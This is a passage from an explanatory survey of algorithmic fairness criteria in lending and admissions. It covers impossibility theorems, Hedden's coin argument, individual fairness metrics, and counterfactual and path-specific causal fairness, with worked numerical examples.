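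However, the criterion that fails may not matter. Two groups that differ only in their taste in music have a nonzero δ, even though a lender that ignores music treats them alike. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that how much a difference matters depends on the application. Their theorem is a good reason to distrust a claim that every criterion is met, but it does not prove that every lender with dissimilar applicants is unfair.

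Their result on approximate fairness is more useful to a lender. Let ε be the gap in selection rates and ρ the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Then in each group

TPR − FPR ≤ (ε + ρ)/(gap in base rates).

The left side measures how well the rule distinguishes repayers from defaulters. Rule 1 has ε = 18 points and ρ = 0, so the limit is 18/30, or 60%, and the rule reaches it exactly. If the lender kept both ε and ρ within 5 points, the limit would fall to 33%. The lender could then approve, for example, 53% of repayers and 20% of defaulters.

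The same limit applies to fair representation learning, a family of methods designed to remove group information from the features so that any model trained on them will be fair. When base rates differ between groups, features that fully satisfy independence and separation cannot help predict the outcome. In tests of three such methods, most of the resulting models fell well short of the limit. Randomized cut-offs for each group reached the limit, up to the point where more accuracy required unequal error rates.

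### A conflict that needs only one criterion

All these results involve at least two criteria or two groups with different data. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) considers a single measure, a model's average loss (for example, its error rate) outside a group divided by its average loss inside the group. A ratio of 1 means the two are equal.

Suppose that groups A and B are the same size, and that the best possible model makes mistakes for 10% of group A and 20% of group B, so its overall error rate is 15%. No model can get below 20% in group B, so equalizing the two error rates (a ratio of 1) requires more mistakes in group A, which raises the overall error rate to at least 20%. In general, let c be the lowest achievable average loss inside a group, and let r be the ratio of the average loss outside the group to the average loss inside it. If r is at most 1, the overall average loss is at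 least rc. If r is larger, the overall average loss is at least rc times the share of people outside the group.

This result adds to the earlier theorems by showing that equality can conflict with accuracy even when base rates are equal and the lender has only one criterion. It also covers tasks with no yes-or-no outcome, such as predicting an income. Than proves the same bound for cases where the model is too simple to capture the patterns in one group. More data would not help in those cases, but a more flexible model might.

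But Than's conclusion that any rule is "either bad or unfair" goes too far. If the lowest achievable error rate were 10% in both groups, the best model would also have equal error rates. The theorem also applies only to quantities that no rule can reduce to zero. It therefore doesn't rule out equal selection rates or equal false negative rates on their own, since a lender can reduce selection rates to zero by refusing everyone and false negative rates to zero by approving everyone.

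Another of Than's theorems concerns learning from limited data when a perfect rule exists. For any learning method, there is some case in which the expected ratio is at least 1/4. A ratio of 1, meaning no disparity, also satisfies this bound, so Than's conclusion that disparity is unavoidable does not follow. Than also argues that strict fairness may require exponentially more data, but the bound behind that claim applies to every learning method, fair or not, so it does not show that fairness itself requires more data.

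### How much the theorems matter in practice

Few regulators would object to true positive rates of 80% and 79%, so the practical question is what becomes possible when small gaps are allowed. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem. If all three conditions hold to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the average score of actual positives is at least 1 − f(ε) in each group, where

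f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

For an error of 1%, f is about 0.11, and for an error of 5%, it is about 0.32. At a tolerance of 5%, the theorem therefore does not rule out the loan example, in which base rates differ by 30 points.

But this bound is loose. An equation in Matsui Smola and Smola's proofs gives the exact relationship for calibrated scores. A weighted average of the two balance gaps equals the gap in base rates times (1 − spread), where the spread is the average score of repayers minus that of defaulters. In the three-score example, the spread in group A is 72 − 42 = 30 points, so the weighted average is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, or 21 points. To reduce it to 5 points, the lender would need a spread of 83 points, which is close to perfect prediction. If the base rates differed by only 7 points, the existing spread of 30 would be enough.

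Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, kept calibration exact and required only one of the two balance conditions, or a single weighted combination of them. Developers can sometimes achieve this by randomly choosing some members of the group with the better predictions and replacing their scores with that group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated but become less informative for that group. Pleiss and colleagues prove that if the other group's predictions cannot be improved, no method can satisfy both calibration and the balance requirement with fewer errors. Satisfying two different combinations at once again requires perfect prediction.

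Suppose a better model raised the average score of group B's repayers from 46% to 66%. To lower the average score of group A's repayers from 72% to 66%, the lender would have to give a randomly chosen half of group A a score of 60%. This would also raise the average score of group A's defaulters from 42% to 51%, moving it further above the average for group B's defaulters.

With the original scores, even this is impossible. If the lender ignored all differences among group A's members and scored everyone at 60%, repayers there would still average 60%, compared with 46% in group B. Equalizing defaulters' average scores fails too, because scoring everyone in group B at 30% would leave its defaulters below the 42% average in group A.

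Pleiss and colleagues found the same obstacle in the COMPAS data when they tried to equalize the average scores of Black and white defendants who were not rearrested. On income data, the method worked but widened the gap between men and women in the other error rate. It did little harm only on heart disease data, where the two age groups already had similar weighted errors. The researchers suggest choosing either calibration or equal error rates, and improving predictions for the group with less accurate ones where possible.

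Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) reached a much more hopeful conclusion in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They looked for yes-or-no decisions whose false positive rates, false negative rates and precision each differed by at most 5 percentage points between groups. On a grid of possible rates, they found many such combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points. They also tested 32 pairings of a prediction task with a sensitive attribute, drawn from five real datasets, and in 29 of them at least one selection of people met all three conditions.

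Whether a solution existed depended on how common the outcome was and how many people were selected. For predicting long commutes in New York, base rates differed by up to 21 percentage points between racial groups, and solutions existed for selecting 5% to 55% of people. For a German exam in Ukraine, base rates were 27% in rural areas and 9% in towns, and no solution existed. In diabetes data, base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, and solutions existed only for selecting 5% to 10% of people.

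These results are compatible with the theorems. Equal precision is a weaker requirement than calibration at every score, and Bell and colleagues selected people with the outcomes already known. They acknowledge that they showed only that a suitable set of people exists, not that a model could find it from the features.

Approving few applicants also makes it easier to keep the gaps between groups small. If the lender approved 12 repayers and 2 defaulters in group A, and 6 repayers and 1 defaulter in group B, both groups would have a precision of 85.7% and a true positive rate of 20%. The false positive rates would be 5% and 1.4%, a gap within the tolerance despite the 30-point difference in base rates. But a defaulter in group A would still be 3.5 times as likely to get a loan as one in group B, as Chouldechova's identity requires.

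The theorems therefore allow all the criteria to come close to holding when base rates differ by a few percentage points, but much less close when base rates differ by 30 points and prediction is poor. A regulator who sets a tolerance should also decide whether it applies to differences or to ratios.

### Hedden's coins

Conflicts between criteria are troubling only if fairness requires the criteria in the first place. In 2021 the philosopher Brian Hedden argued that it does not require most of them. He imagined people who each receive a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and who are then assigned to one of two rooms. A predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. His argument has three steps:

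1. The predictor is perfectly fair. It uses all the relevant information about each person, ignores which room they are in and could not be more accurate.
2. For some ways of distributing the coins, it violates every standard statistical criterion except calibration within groups.
3. A fair predictor cannot violate a condition that fairness requires. None of the violated criteria is therefore a requirement of fairness.

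The second step is a matter of calculation. Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labeled 75% and 8 with coins labeled 12.5%, while room B has 10 labeled 60% and 10 labeled 40%. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
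| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people who got heads | 69% | 52% |
| Average score of people who got tails | 31% | 48% |

The gaps arise because the labels in room A are more informative, not because of base rates, which are equal here. An auditor who relied on error rates would report discrimination against the people in room B, even though nobody has wronged them.

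Most critics dispute the first step, or the move from coins to people. *People are not coins*, as its authors summarize it for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that Hedden's reasoning does not apply to most automated decisions made today. A coin's label describes that coin, whereas a lender's estimate for an applicant comes from how other people with similar records behaved. The applicant can object to being judged by other people's conduct, an objection that the owner of a coin does not have. The paper accepts that fairness does not always require the criteria, but suggests that it may require them for some of the most widely used systems.

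This reply shows that the argument is incomplete, but does not establish which criterion should be added to it. An applicant whose group has scarce or misleading records has a strong complaint. But the same differences in error rates can still appear when the records are equally good for everyone, and then it is harder to say who has done anything wrong.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari argue that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different statistical prospects of benefit or harm. If the two rooms stand for races and a prediction of heads leads to jail, then under this principle the predictor is fair if a person's risk is what justifies jailing them, because people with the same label get the same treatment. It is unfair if only their actual future conduct could justify jail, because people who would get tails are jailed 40% of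 the time in one room and 30% in the other. Hedden's first step is therefore more convincing for loans, where lenders price risk openly, than for punishment.

Robert Long (2020), in *Against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness*, sides with Hedden on error rates. He points out that a trade-off between calibration and equal false positive rates assumes that both capture something important, and he denies that equal false positive rates do. A harmless defendant in jail still has a serious complaint, but it need not be about the other group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls such complaints non-comparative. Jailing more harmless people of another race would equalize the rates without answering this defendant's complaint.

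Others, including the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, treat unequal error rates as evidence of unfairness rather than unfairness itself. A gap might come from a stricter cut-off or neglected information, but it can also come from infra-marginality. Hedden's example doesn't refute this position, since evidence can be misleading. Auditors can also apply the position by comparing measured error rates with expected ones. From the labels alone, an auditor could work out that the false positive rate in room B should be about 40%, so a measured rate of 60% would need another explanation, such as wrong labels or a lower cut-off for that room.

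## Individual fairness: treating similar people similarly

Under Rule 1, the lender approves 24 of the 30 applicants in group B who would repay. Suppose it refused the one with the strongest finances and approved the one with the weakest instead. Since both would repay, every rate in the earlier tables would stay the same. The refused applicant would still have clear grounds to complain that the lender approved people whose finances were no stronger than hers.

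*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposes that similar people should be treated similarly. In one example, the most talented students in a minority go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An employer who knows only the majority's habits looks for talent by recruiting finance students from both groups at equal rates, and so picks the less talented members of the minority. A measure of similarity that takes group membership into account could correct this mistake.

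### The Lipschitz condition

Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people for the purpose of one task, such as lending. It is 0 for people who are alike in every way that matters and larger for people who are less alike. This function is the similarity metric. A rule M gives each person a probability of each possible outcome, and it is individually fair if

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y,

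where D measures how differently the rule treats them. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It limits how fast treatment can change as people become less alike. The comparison is always with another person, whereas causal criteria compare an applicant with a hypothetical version of herself.

Dwork and colleagues offer two choices for D. The simpler is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the two people's chances of any outcome or set of outcomes. For a yes-or-no decision, it is the gap between their approval probabilities, as Dwork and Ilvento (2018) note in *Fairness Under Composition*.

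If d is the difference in estimated repayment chance, two applicants with estimates of 0.54 and 0.56 are 0.02 apart. A lender that approves the first with a probability of 50% must then approve the second with a probability between 48% and 52%. A cut-off at 0.55 gives them probabilities of 0% and 100%, a gap fifty times the limit. Moving the cut-off creates the same problem for a different pair. When people's features vary continuously, the only non-random rules that satisfy the condition are to approve everyone or refuse everyone, as Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*. Any more useful rule must involve chance, such as approving each applicant with a probability equal to her estimated chance of repaying.

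The second choice for D compares ratios. If two people are a distance d apart, neither may be more than e^d times as likely as the other to get any outcome. The choice between this and total variation matters most when probabilities are small. At a distance of 0.02, total variation allows one person a 1% chance of a loan and another a 3% chance, but the ratio version allows the second person at most 1.02%. Under the ratio version, the lender also can't refuse anyone with certainty unless it refuses everyone, because if one person's chance of a loan is zero, everyone else's must be zero too.

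### Lotteries near the line

Two applicants' estimates of 0.54 and 0.56 may differ only because of noise in the data. If the cut-off falls between them, one applicant gets a loan and the other doesn't because of that noise. A lottery gives them nearly equal chances, and such weak evidence can justify little more difference in treatment than that.

A lender that approves loans by lottery can satisfy individual fairness and still approve one of two identical applicants while refusing the other, because the condition only requires that they have the same chance of approval. The lender can give the refused applicant no reason except bad luck, and the applicant cannot tell from these two decisions whether the draw was honest. An auditor would need the probabilities themselves or a large number of decisions to check.

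Cerbone (2021), in *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, reports a puzzle from Cynthia Dwork about ten sentencing cases and five prison beds. People find it unacceptable to choose who goes to prison by lottery, but they accept a judge who hears the cases in random order, imprisons the first five, and releases the rest because the prison is full. Each person has a 50% chance of prison under either procedure. If the two procedures differ in fairness, then fairness depends on something besides probabilities, but the individual fairness condition restricts only probabilities.

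Sharp lines also have advantages. People can know in advance which side they fall on, and officials have no discretion to abuse. Johnson and Jordan object that the principle of treating like cases alike would forbid one such line, a minimum driving age. In lending, graded offers may avoid the choice between a lottery and a sharp line. If the output is a credit score or the size of a loan, the lender can apply the condition directly to the difference between two people's scores or loans, without using chance.

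### The linear program

The condition rules out some decision rules but leaves the lender to choose among the rest. If L(x, a) is the lender's loss from giving outcome a to person x, and μ_x(a) is the probability that x gets that outcome, the lender chooses the probabilities to minimise

the average over all x of Σ_a μ_x(a) L(x, a),

subject to D(μ_x, μ_y) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair, with each person's probabilities adding up to 1. With either choice of D, this is a linear program. A solution always exists, because giving everyone the same probabilities makes every D zero.

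Consider the earlier lender with three possible scores, and ignore groups. Suppose it earns 45 on a repaid loan and loses 55 on a default, so that it breaks even at a repayment chance of 55%. With d again equal to the difference in scores, the linear program gives these approval probabilities:

| Score | Applicants | Average profit per loan | Most profitable rule | Most profitable fair rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
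| 90% | 50 | 35 | 100% | 70% |
| 50% | 50 | −5 | 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 100 | −35 | 0% | 0% |

The fair rule lowers expected profit from 1,750 to 1,150. On average, the lender turns away 15 people who have a 90% chance of repaying and approves 15 who have a 50% chance. The safest applicants cannot have more than a 70% chance of a loan unless the riskiest have some chance too, and lending to the riskiest costs more than it gains.

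This result depends heavily on the scale of the metric. If a regulator tripled all distances and capped them at 1, the safest applicants would be at a distance of 1 from everyone else, and the lender could go back to approving all of them and nobody else. Dwork and colleagues say that total variation needs a metric on which very dissimilar people are almost 1 apart. Somebody must therefore decide how different two borrowers must be before the lender may approve one with probability 1 and the other with probability 0.

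The program also grows quickly, because each pair of people adds a constraint. Two hundred applicants form 19,900 pairs, and a million form about 500 billion. As a partial remedy, Dwork and colleagues borrowed a method from research on differential privacy that assigns probabilities by a formula instead of solving the whole program. They proved that its loss stays bounded for some well-behaved metrics. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics without revealing whether any one person's record was used. It requires that adding or removing one record change the probability of any published answer by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a small number. This is the ratio version of individual fairness, with databases in place of people and a distance of ε for each record by which two databases differ.

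### Who sets the metric

All of this assumes that someone has supplied d. Dwork and colleagues call justifying its availability one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They expect a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and want it to be public and open to revision. Lenders with different aims could then use the same metric. One might market a product to people with good credit and another to people with poor credit, while both treat similar people similarly. (Whether the two groups also end up with equal selection rates depends on how far apart the metric places them.)

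According to Ben-David and colleagues, researchers often use whatever metric is easily available, or even derive one from the output of the model they are checking. The examples above have this flaw, since they use the lender's own estimates. The lender that scored everyone in North at 70% and everyone in South at 20% would satisfy the condition perfectly by its own metric if it approved people with those probabilities. A woman in South with a high income and no debts could not use the condition to object, because the metric would place her at a distance of zero from her poorest neighbour.

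Different communities may also disagree about who is similar. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) considers letting each community set the standard for its own members, but warns that this would allow a score of 0 for everyone in one community and 1 for everyone in another. Some authority would still have to decide how to compare people across communities.

### Learning the metric from human judgments

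If nobody can write the metric down, researchers may be able to infer it from answers to simpler questions. Few people could say whether two borrowers are 0.1 or 0.2 apart. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) therefore ask experts only which people are equally deserving. They record the answers as a graph that links each pair judged similar, then train a model to treat linked people alike. The experts need to judge only a small sample of the training data, and no new applicants once the model is trained.

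Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, approximates the numerical metric by questioning a human "arbiter", assumed to be knowledgeable and free of explicit bias. Most of the questions are relative, such as whether an applicant is more like one person or another. Her method also needs a few numerical answers, and it requires the relative answers to contain no mistakes.

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use only relative questions and allow for mistakes. They assume that an expert who compares person i with persons j and k will call j the more similar with probability

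e^(d(i,k)²) / (e^(d(i,j)²) + e^(d(i,k)²)).

If the squared distances are 1 to j and 2 to k, the expert gives the right answer 73% of the time. As the two distances get closer, this falls toward 50%. The researchers also assume a Mahalanobis metric, which is the straight-line distance after weighting each feature or combination of features. Their algorithm searches for the weights that best explain the answers. They prove that its estimate approaches the true metric as the number of people grows. In experiments where they knew the true metric, a model trained to be fair by the estimated metric was about as fair by the true one.

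These results show that the algorithm can recover a metric of the assumed form, but not that people's judgments have that form. A Mahalanobis metric treats a $5,000 difference in income between two poor applicants the same as one between two rich applicants, unless the analyst rescales income first. People may also care about how someone reached their present position. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) asked participants to judge pairs of people to test whether they gave more weight to a feature's total value or to how it had changed over time. A lender who considered the change would favour an applicant who has been paying down her debt over one who owes the same amount but has not.

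Researchers can also use people's judgments about fairness to decide how to measure similarity. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) describes an experiment with tools that predict reoffending. Crowdworkers judged whether it was fair to give the same or different results to two people whom a similarity function rated as close. If a function that includes race conflicts with these judgments significantly more often than one that omits it, the researchers conclude that race does not belong in the metric. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) tests whether ratings of one person at a time could replace comparisons between people, since institutions may already have such ratings.

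In *EARN Fairness* (2024), a study of credit decisions, six lay participants liked a criterion based on similarity between people because it let them compare their result with those of others like them. Five participants objected that similarity cannot be measured objectively. These numbers are too small to show which view is more common, but the objection would matter to a regulator who wants applicants to accept the metric.

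Uncertainty about the metric can force larger changes to decisions. Suppose five applicants have approval probabilities of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and that similar applicants may differ by at most 5 percentage points. Under one metric, the first and second applicants are similar, as are the third and fourth, and the lender can comply without changing any probability by more than 10 points. The same is true under another metric, where the similar pairs are the second and third, and the fourth and fifth. But a lender that does not know which metric applies must satisfy both, which forces all five probabilities into a 20-point range and changes some of them by 40 points. Shah proves that with n people, committing to a rule before the metric is known can require changes up to n − 1 times as large as waiting would. Asking the panel a few more questions may therefore be worthwhile.

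### Guarantees from a sample of pairs

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, make no assumption about the form of the metric. A panel judges the distances for a random sample of pairs, and the developer gives up on protecting every individual pair. Instead, the developer picks a large collection of sets of pairs, called comparisons. One might contain all pairs in which both people have steady jobs and low debts. The model's predictions f satisfy metric multifairness if, for every set S in the collection,

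the average of |f(x) − f(y)| over S ≤ the average of d(x, y) over S + τ,

where τ is a small tolerance.

The choice of comparisons matters. If the only comparison were between all of group A and all of group B, the average distance would be large because group A has better credit on average. The lender could then treat everyone in group A better than everyone in group B, including group B's well-qualified applicants. A comparison between the well-qualified members of each group would prevent this, because the average distance between them is small. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which comparisons will matter, and can include every set that a few features or a short decision tree can define.

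The number of judgments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a million comparisons require about twice as many judgments as a thousand. But each comparison must make up a reasonable share of the sampled pairs, which leaves very small groups unprotected. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can do much better without making its predictions nearly useless. They also prove that, under a standard assumption in cryptography, no fast algorithm can find good predictions for every collection of comparisons.

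Individuals get a weaker guarantee than under the original condition. Suppose the average distance across a set of pairs is 0.02 and τ is 0.03. Then, for at least three quarters of the pairs, the gap in predictions exceeds the distance by no more than 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. The remaining pairs have no guarantee, and an applicant cannot tell whether a pair that includes her is one of them.

### Fleisher's objections

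In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, the philosopher Will Fleisher (2021) accepts that individual fairness is a useful tool but denies that it defines fairness. He gives four reasons, which would hold even if a similarity metric were easy to elicit.

Treating similar people similarly is not enough to guarantee fairness. A college that rejected every applicant would meet this condition, yet able students could rightly call the rejections unfair. Defendants could make the same complaint if the makers of a risk tool raised everyone's score by the same amount for no reason. Fleisher knows of no reply that shows the condition to be a full definition of fairness, though a defender can still call it one requirement among several. Ben-David and colleagues hold that fairness always involves a comparison with other people, so the college has wronged its applicants without treating any of them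 unfairly relative to the others. This view preserves the condition by narrowing the meaning of "unfair", but preventing groundless refusals still requires another test, such as accuracy.

Metrics learned from people can carry their prejudices. Asking more people averages out random errors, but it does not remove a prejudice that most of them share. Ilvento assumes that the arbiter has no explicit bias, but the arbiter could still have biases they are unaware of. One answer is that every moral theory relies on human judgments, which philosophers test against general principles and revise where the two conflict. A regulator could test and revise a learned metric in the same way, and could also compare the model's rates across groups, which may reveal a bias that is not visible in any single pair of people. Fleisher recommends using individual and group criteria together.

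The choice of metric also presupposes a moral judgment about which people count as similar. Fleisher describes a university where racism holds back Black students, so a model trained to predict success prefers white applicants over Black applicants with the same records. Another university adds points to Black applicants' test scores because they have had less access to test preparation and the test may be biased. Its metric might place a Black applicant with a score of 1250 close to a white applicant with 1400. Each university satisfies individual fairness under its own metric, so distinguishing the two cases requires a prior judgment about the proper use of race.

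This objection is decisive against individual fairness as a definition, but not as a method of enforcement. Once a regulator has made the moral judgments, the metric records them in one place, and the condition applies them to every pair of applicants, including pairs that nobody considered. Publishing the metric would also show critics which judgments they could dispute. The first university, for example, would have to state openly that it counts race as a reason to treat two equally qualified students differently.

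Finally, some values may not fit on one scale. Suppose an admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Both have test scores of 1300. Claire then retakes the test and gets 1320. The committee clearly prefers the new Claire to the old one, but it still cannot choose between her and Bridget. Fleisher infers that Bridget must be at a distance of almost zero from both versions of Claire, while the two versions are further apart. No metric allows this, because the distance between two points can never exceed the sum of their distances to a third.

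Dwork and colleagues note in a footnote that their definition does not strictly require d to obey this rule. Dropping the rule does not help much, because differences in treatment obey it anyway. If Bridget's chance of admission must be close to that of each version of Claire, the two versions' chances must also be fairly close to each other.

A better reply is to deny that Bridget and Claire are similar. The committee's indecision shows that it ranks neither above the other, but a volunteer and a young scientist can be hard to rank and still be very different. A metric can place them far apart without implying that either is better, which removes the contradiction. The drawback is that the condition would then hardly restrict how differently the college could treat them, in the kind of case where applicants might most want guidance.

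### Choosing between imperfect rules

A lender with real data will probably violate the condition for some pairs under any rule, so it needs a way to compare rules that are all somewhat unfair. Ben-David and colleagues start from individual violations, where a refused applicant can point to a similar person whom the lender approved. This pair remains evidence of unfairness however many other people apply, whereas a few more applicants can open or close a gap in selection rates. The original condition does not identify which member of the pair was wronged, so Ben-David and colleagues also rank the outcomes and count the person with the worse one as mistreated.

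An auditor can then calculate the share of people who are mistreated, or the smallest share of decisions the lender would have to change to make the rule fair. The first roughly measures how many people could sue, and the second how much it would cost to comply. The two measures can rank rules in opposite orders. Suppose 100 applicants are all similar to one another. If the lender approves only one, 99% are mistreated, but the lender can comply by changing a single decision. It would refuse the one person it had approved, which helps nobody. If it approves 50, only 50% are mistreated, but it would have to change 50 decisions.

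Under a more cautious test, one rule ranks above another only if every pair that is evidence against the first is also evidence against the second. Everyone mistreated under the higher-ranked rule would also be mistreated under the other. But this test leaves many rules unranked, including the two just described, since each separates some pairs that the other treats alike. Ben-David and colleagues also suggest calculating the share of mistreated people separately for each group. If the share were 40% in group B and 10% in group A, an auditor could report the gap and still show each mistreated applicant a similar person who got a better result.

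## Causal criteria: would the decision have been different?

Causal criteria compare a refused applicant with a hypothetical version of herself who belongs to the other group. To make this comparison, an auditor needs to know how group membership affects income, debts and repayment. Lending records alone do not contain this information.

### Different causes behind the same data

The group criteria use only the sensitive attribute, the outcome and the score or decision. Hardt and colleagues call such tests oblivious and constructed two cases that no oblivious test can distinguish. In the first, a lender scores applicants on their financial records and then adds points for everyone in group A, because members of group A repay more often than others with the same record. In the second, repayment depends only on wealth, group A is wealthier on average, and the score is the applicant's wealth.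 The first score looks like profiling, while the second does not seem directly discriminatory.

The researchers chose the numbers so that in both cases about 88% of one group and 12% of the other repay, and the two lenders' scores have the same distribution among each group's repayers and the same distribution among its defaulters. Both scores therefore violate separation by the same amount. The first lender can fix this by dropping the bonus for group A. The second has to subtract points from everyone in group A, although those points reflected real wealth. Seeing the applicants' features would not help the auditor much without some assumption about what causes what.

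### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram makes such assumptions explicit. It has a point for each variable, and an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second.

The textbook example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) recount in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, regardless of sex. If 60% of the men and 37.5% of the women apply to the first, and the rest apply to the second, the university admits 44% of the men and 35% of the women.

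The diagram for this case has an arrow from sex to choice of department and another from department to admission. A third arrow, directly from sex to admission, would mean that committees treated men and women differently within a department. Each variable with an incoming arrow also has an equation that gives its value in terms of the variables pointing to it and some unobserved background traits, written U.

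### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to another group. For a person with features x and group a, the condition is

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′. The left side describes her prediction as things are. The right side describes what it would have been if her group had been a′ and everything that her group influences had changed accordingly. Her background traits stay the same.

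In the loan example, let A be 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B. Suppose employers discriminate against group B, so that income in thousands of dollars is

X = 30 + 10A + U.

The lender's score is 35 + X, read as a percentage, and it approves anyone above 86%. Take an applicant in group B who earns $45,000 and therefore scores 80%. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer her background traits. Since 45 = 30 + U, her U is 15.
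2. Change the sensitive attribute from 0 to 1.
3. Recompute everything that depends on it. Her income would be 30 + 10 + 15 = 55, and her score 90%.

The lender refuses her but would have approved her if she had belonged to group A. Its score is not counterfactually fair, even though it satisfies unawareness.

A score that depends only on U satisfies counterfactual fairness. One such score is 75 + U, which gives her 90% in either group. But the lender has to know her group to calculate U, and someone in group A with the same $45,000 income has a U of 5 and scores only 80%. Counterfactual fairness can therefore require a lender to treat two people with identical finances differently because of their group, which violates unawareness.

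As with women's COMPAS scores, using the sensitive attribute can make predictions more accurate. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. People of one race also prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that uses only colour overcharges people of that race. In a linear model, an insurer that uses both colour and race can separate the two reasons for buying a red car and charge only for aggression.

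This shortcut fails when the outcome is itself affected by discrimination. The general method is to infer U for each person in the training data and train the model only on U and on features that the sensitive attribute does not affect. Kusner and colleagues tried it on survey data from 21,790 American law students. They predicted first-year grades from the parts of students' test scores and earlier grades that race and sex did not explain. The typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. The loss of accuracy is small, and some of it may not be real, because the researchers believed the first-year grades were themselves biased. They used data simulated from their own causal model to test whether the simpler models were fair, so those results hold only if the causal model is right.

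A lender may object that the risk is real whatever its cause. Silva (2024), who helped to invent the criterion, takes this objection seriously in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He imagines a business owner whose customers are prejudiced against her ethnic group. A counterfactually fair score leaves out this disadvantage, but she may still go bankrupt and be left in debt. Silva suggests that lenders use an ordinary risk estimate to screen out extreme cases and rank the remaining applicants by the fair score. He also suggests that governments or charities share the losses, since the usual argument for refusing her assumes that she must bear most of the cost of failure.

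### Approving some routes and not others

At Berkeley, sex affected admission through applicants' choice of department, and many people see nothing wrong with that. Path-specific fairness allows the sensitive attribute to affect the decision through approved causal paths. To test for this, an auditor changes the attribute only along the other paths and checks whether the decision stays the same.

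Suppose that $6,000 of the $10,000 income gap arises because members of group B work in different occupations, and $4,000 because employers pay them less for the same work. If the route through occupation is acceptable, the relevant comparison for the applicant above is an income of $49,000. Her score would then be 84%, below the cut-off. If neither route is acceptable, the comparison is an income of $55,000, and her score would be 90%. Whether she should get the loan therefore depends on whether we consider the route through occupation acceptable.

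No data can settle that question. Kusner and colleagues accept the route through department at Berkeley if applicants chose their departments freely, and acknowledge that this is a judgement. Silva likewise insists that people must decide which attributes to protect, because no automated procedure should make value judgements. A lender that profits from the answer is badly placed to decide, so the decision falls to legislatures, regulators and courts. The US Supreme Court in effect ruled on such a route in *Griggs*, when it rejected Duke Power's diploma requirement.

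### Assumptions that no data can test

The equation for income also assumes what each person would earn in the other group. Suppose half of group B earns $35,000 and half $45,000, while half of group A earns $45,000 and half $55,000. According to the equation, everyone in group B would earn $10,000 more in group A. But the data fit another assumption equally well, in which the people who earn $35,000 would earn $55,000 and those who earn $45,000 would still earn $45,000. Under that assumption the score 75 + U is unfair, because the applicant who gets 90% would get only 80% as a member of group A. Even an experiment that assigned people to groups at random could not show which assumption is true, since nobody belongs to both groups at once.

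This also counters the claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022). Under either story, half of each group scores 80% and half 90%, so the score satisfies demographic parity, but it is counterfactually fair under only one of them. Silva proves more generally that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness.

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the equations are "in general unfalsifiable" and recommend treating them as provisional. Where several causal models are plausible, they suggest requiring approximate fairness under all of them. That protects applicants against a wrong guess about which model is correct, but it can leave little information to base a decision on. In the example, a score is exactly fair under both models only if it is the same for everyone.

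### The theorem about college admissions

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, found that causal criteria can lead to decisions that nobody wants. They consider a college that can admit a fixed share of its applicants. The value of admitting someone with features x is

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if the person is in the target group, otherwise 0),

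where λ, which is never negative, is the weight given to racial diversity. Stakeholders may disagree about λ. The theorem assumes that they agree on how to rank applicants within each race and on whether admitting a given applicant does any good at all. It also assumes that applicants' values are spread smoothly, so that no large block of them is exactly tied.

Under these assumptions, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness is Pareto dominated, meaning that the college could adopt another policy that is better for every stakeholder. The same is true of a causal version of equalized odds, which requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and among those who would not. "Almost every" is a technical term here, meaning that exceptions exist but are negligibly rare among all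 possible distributions.

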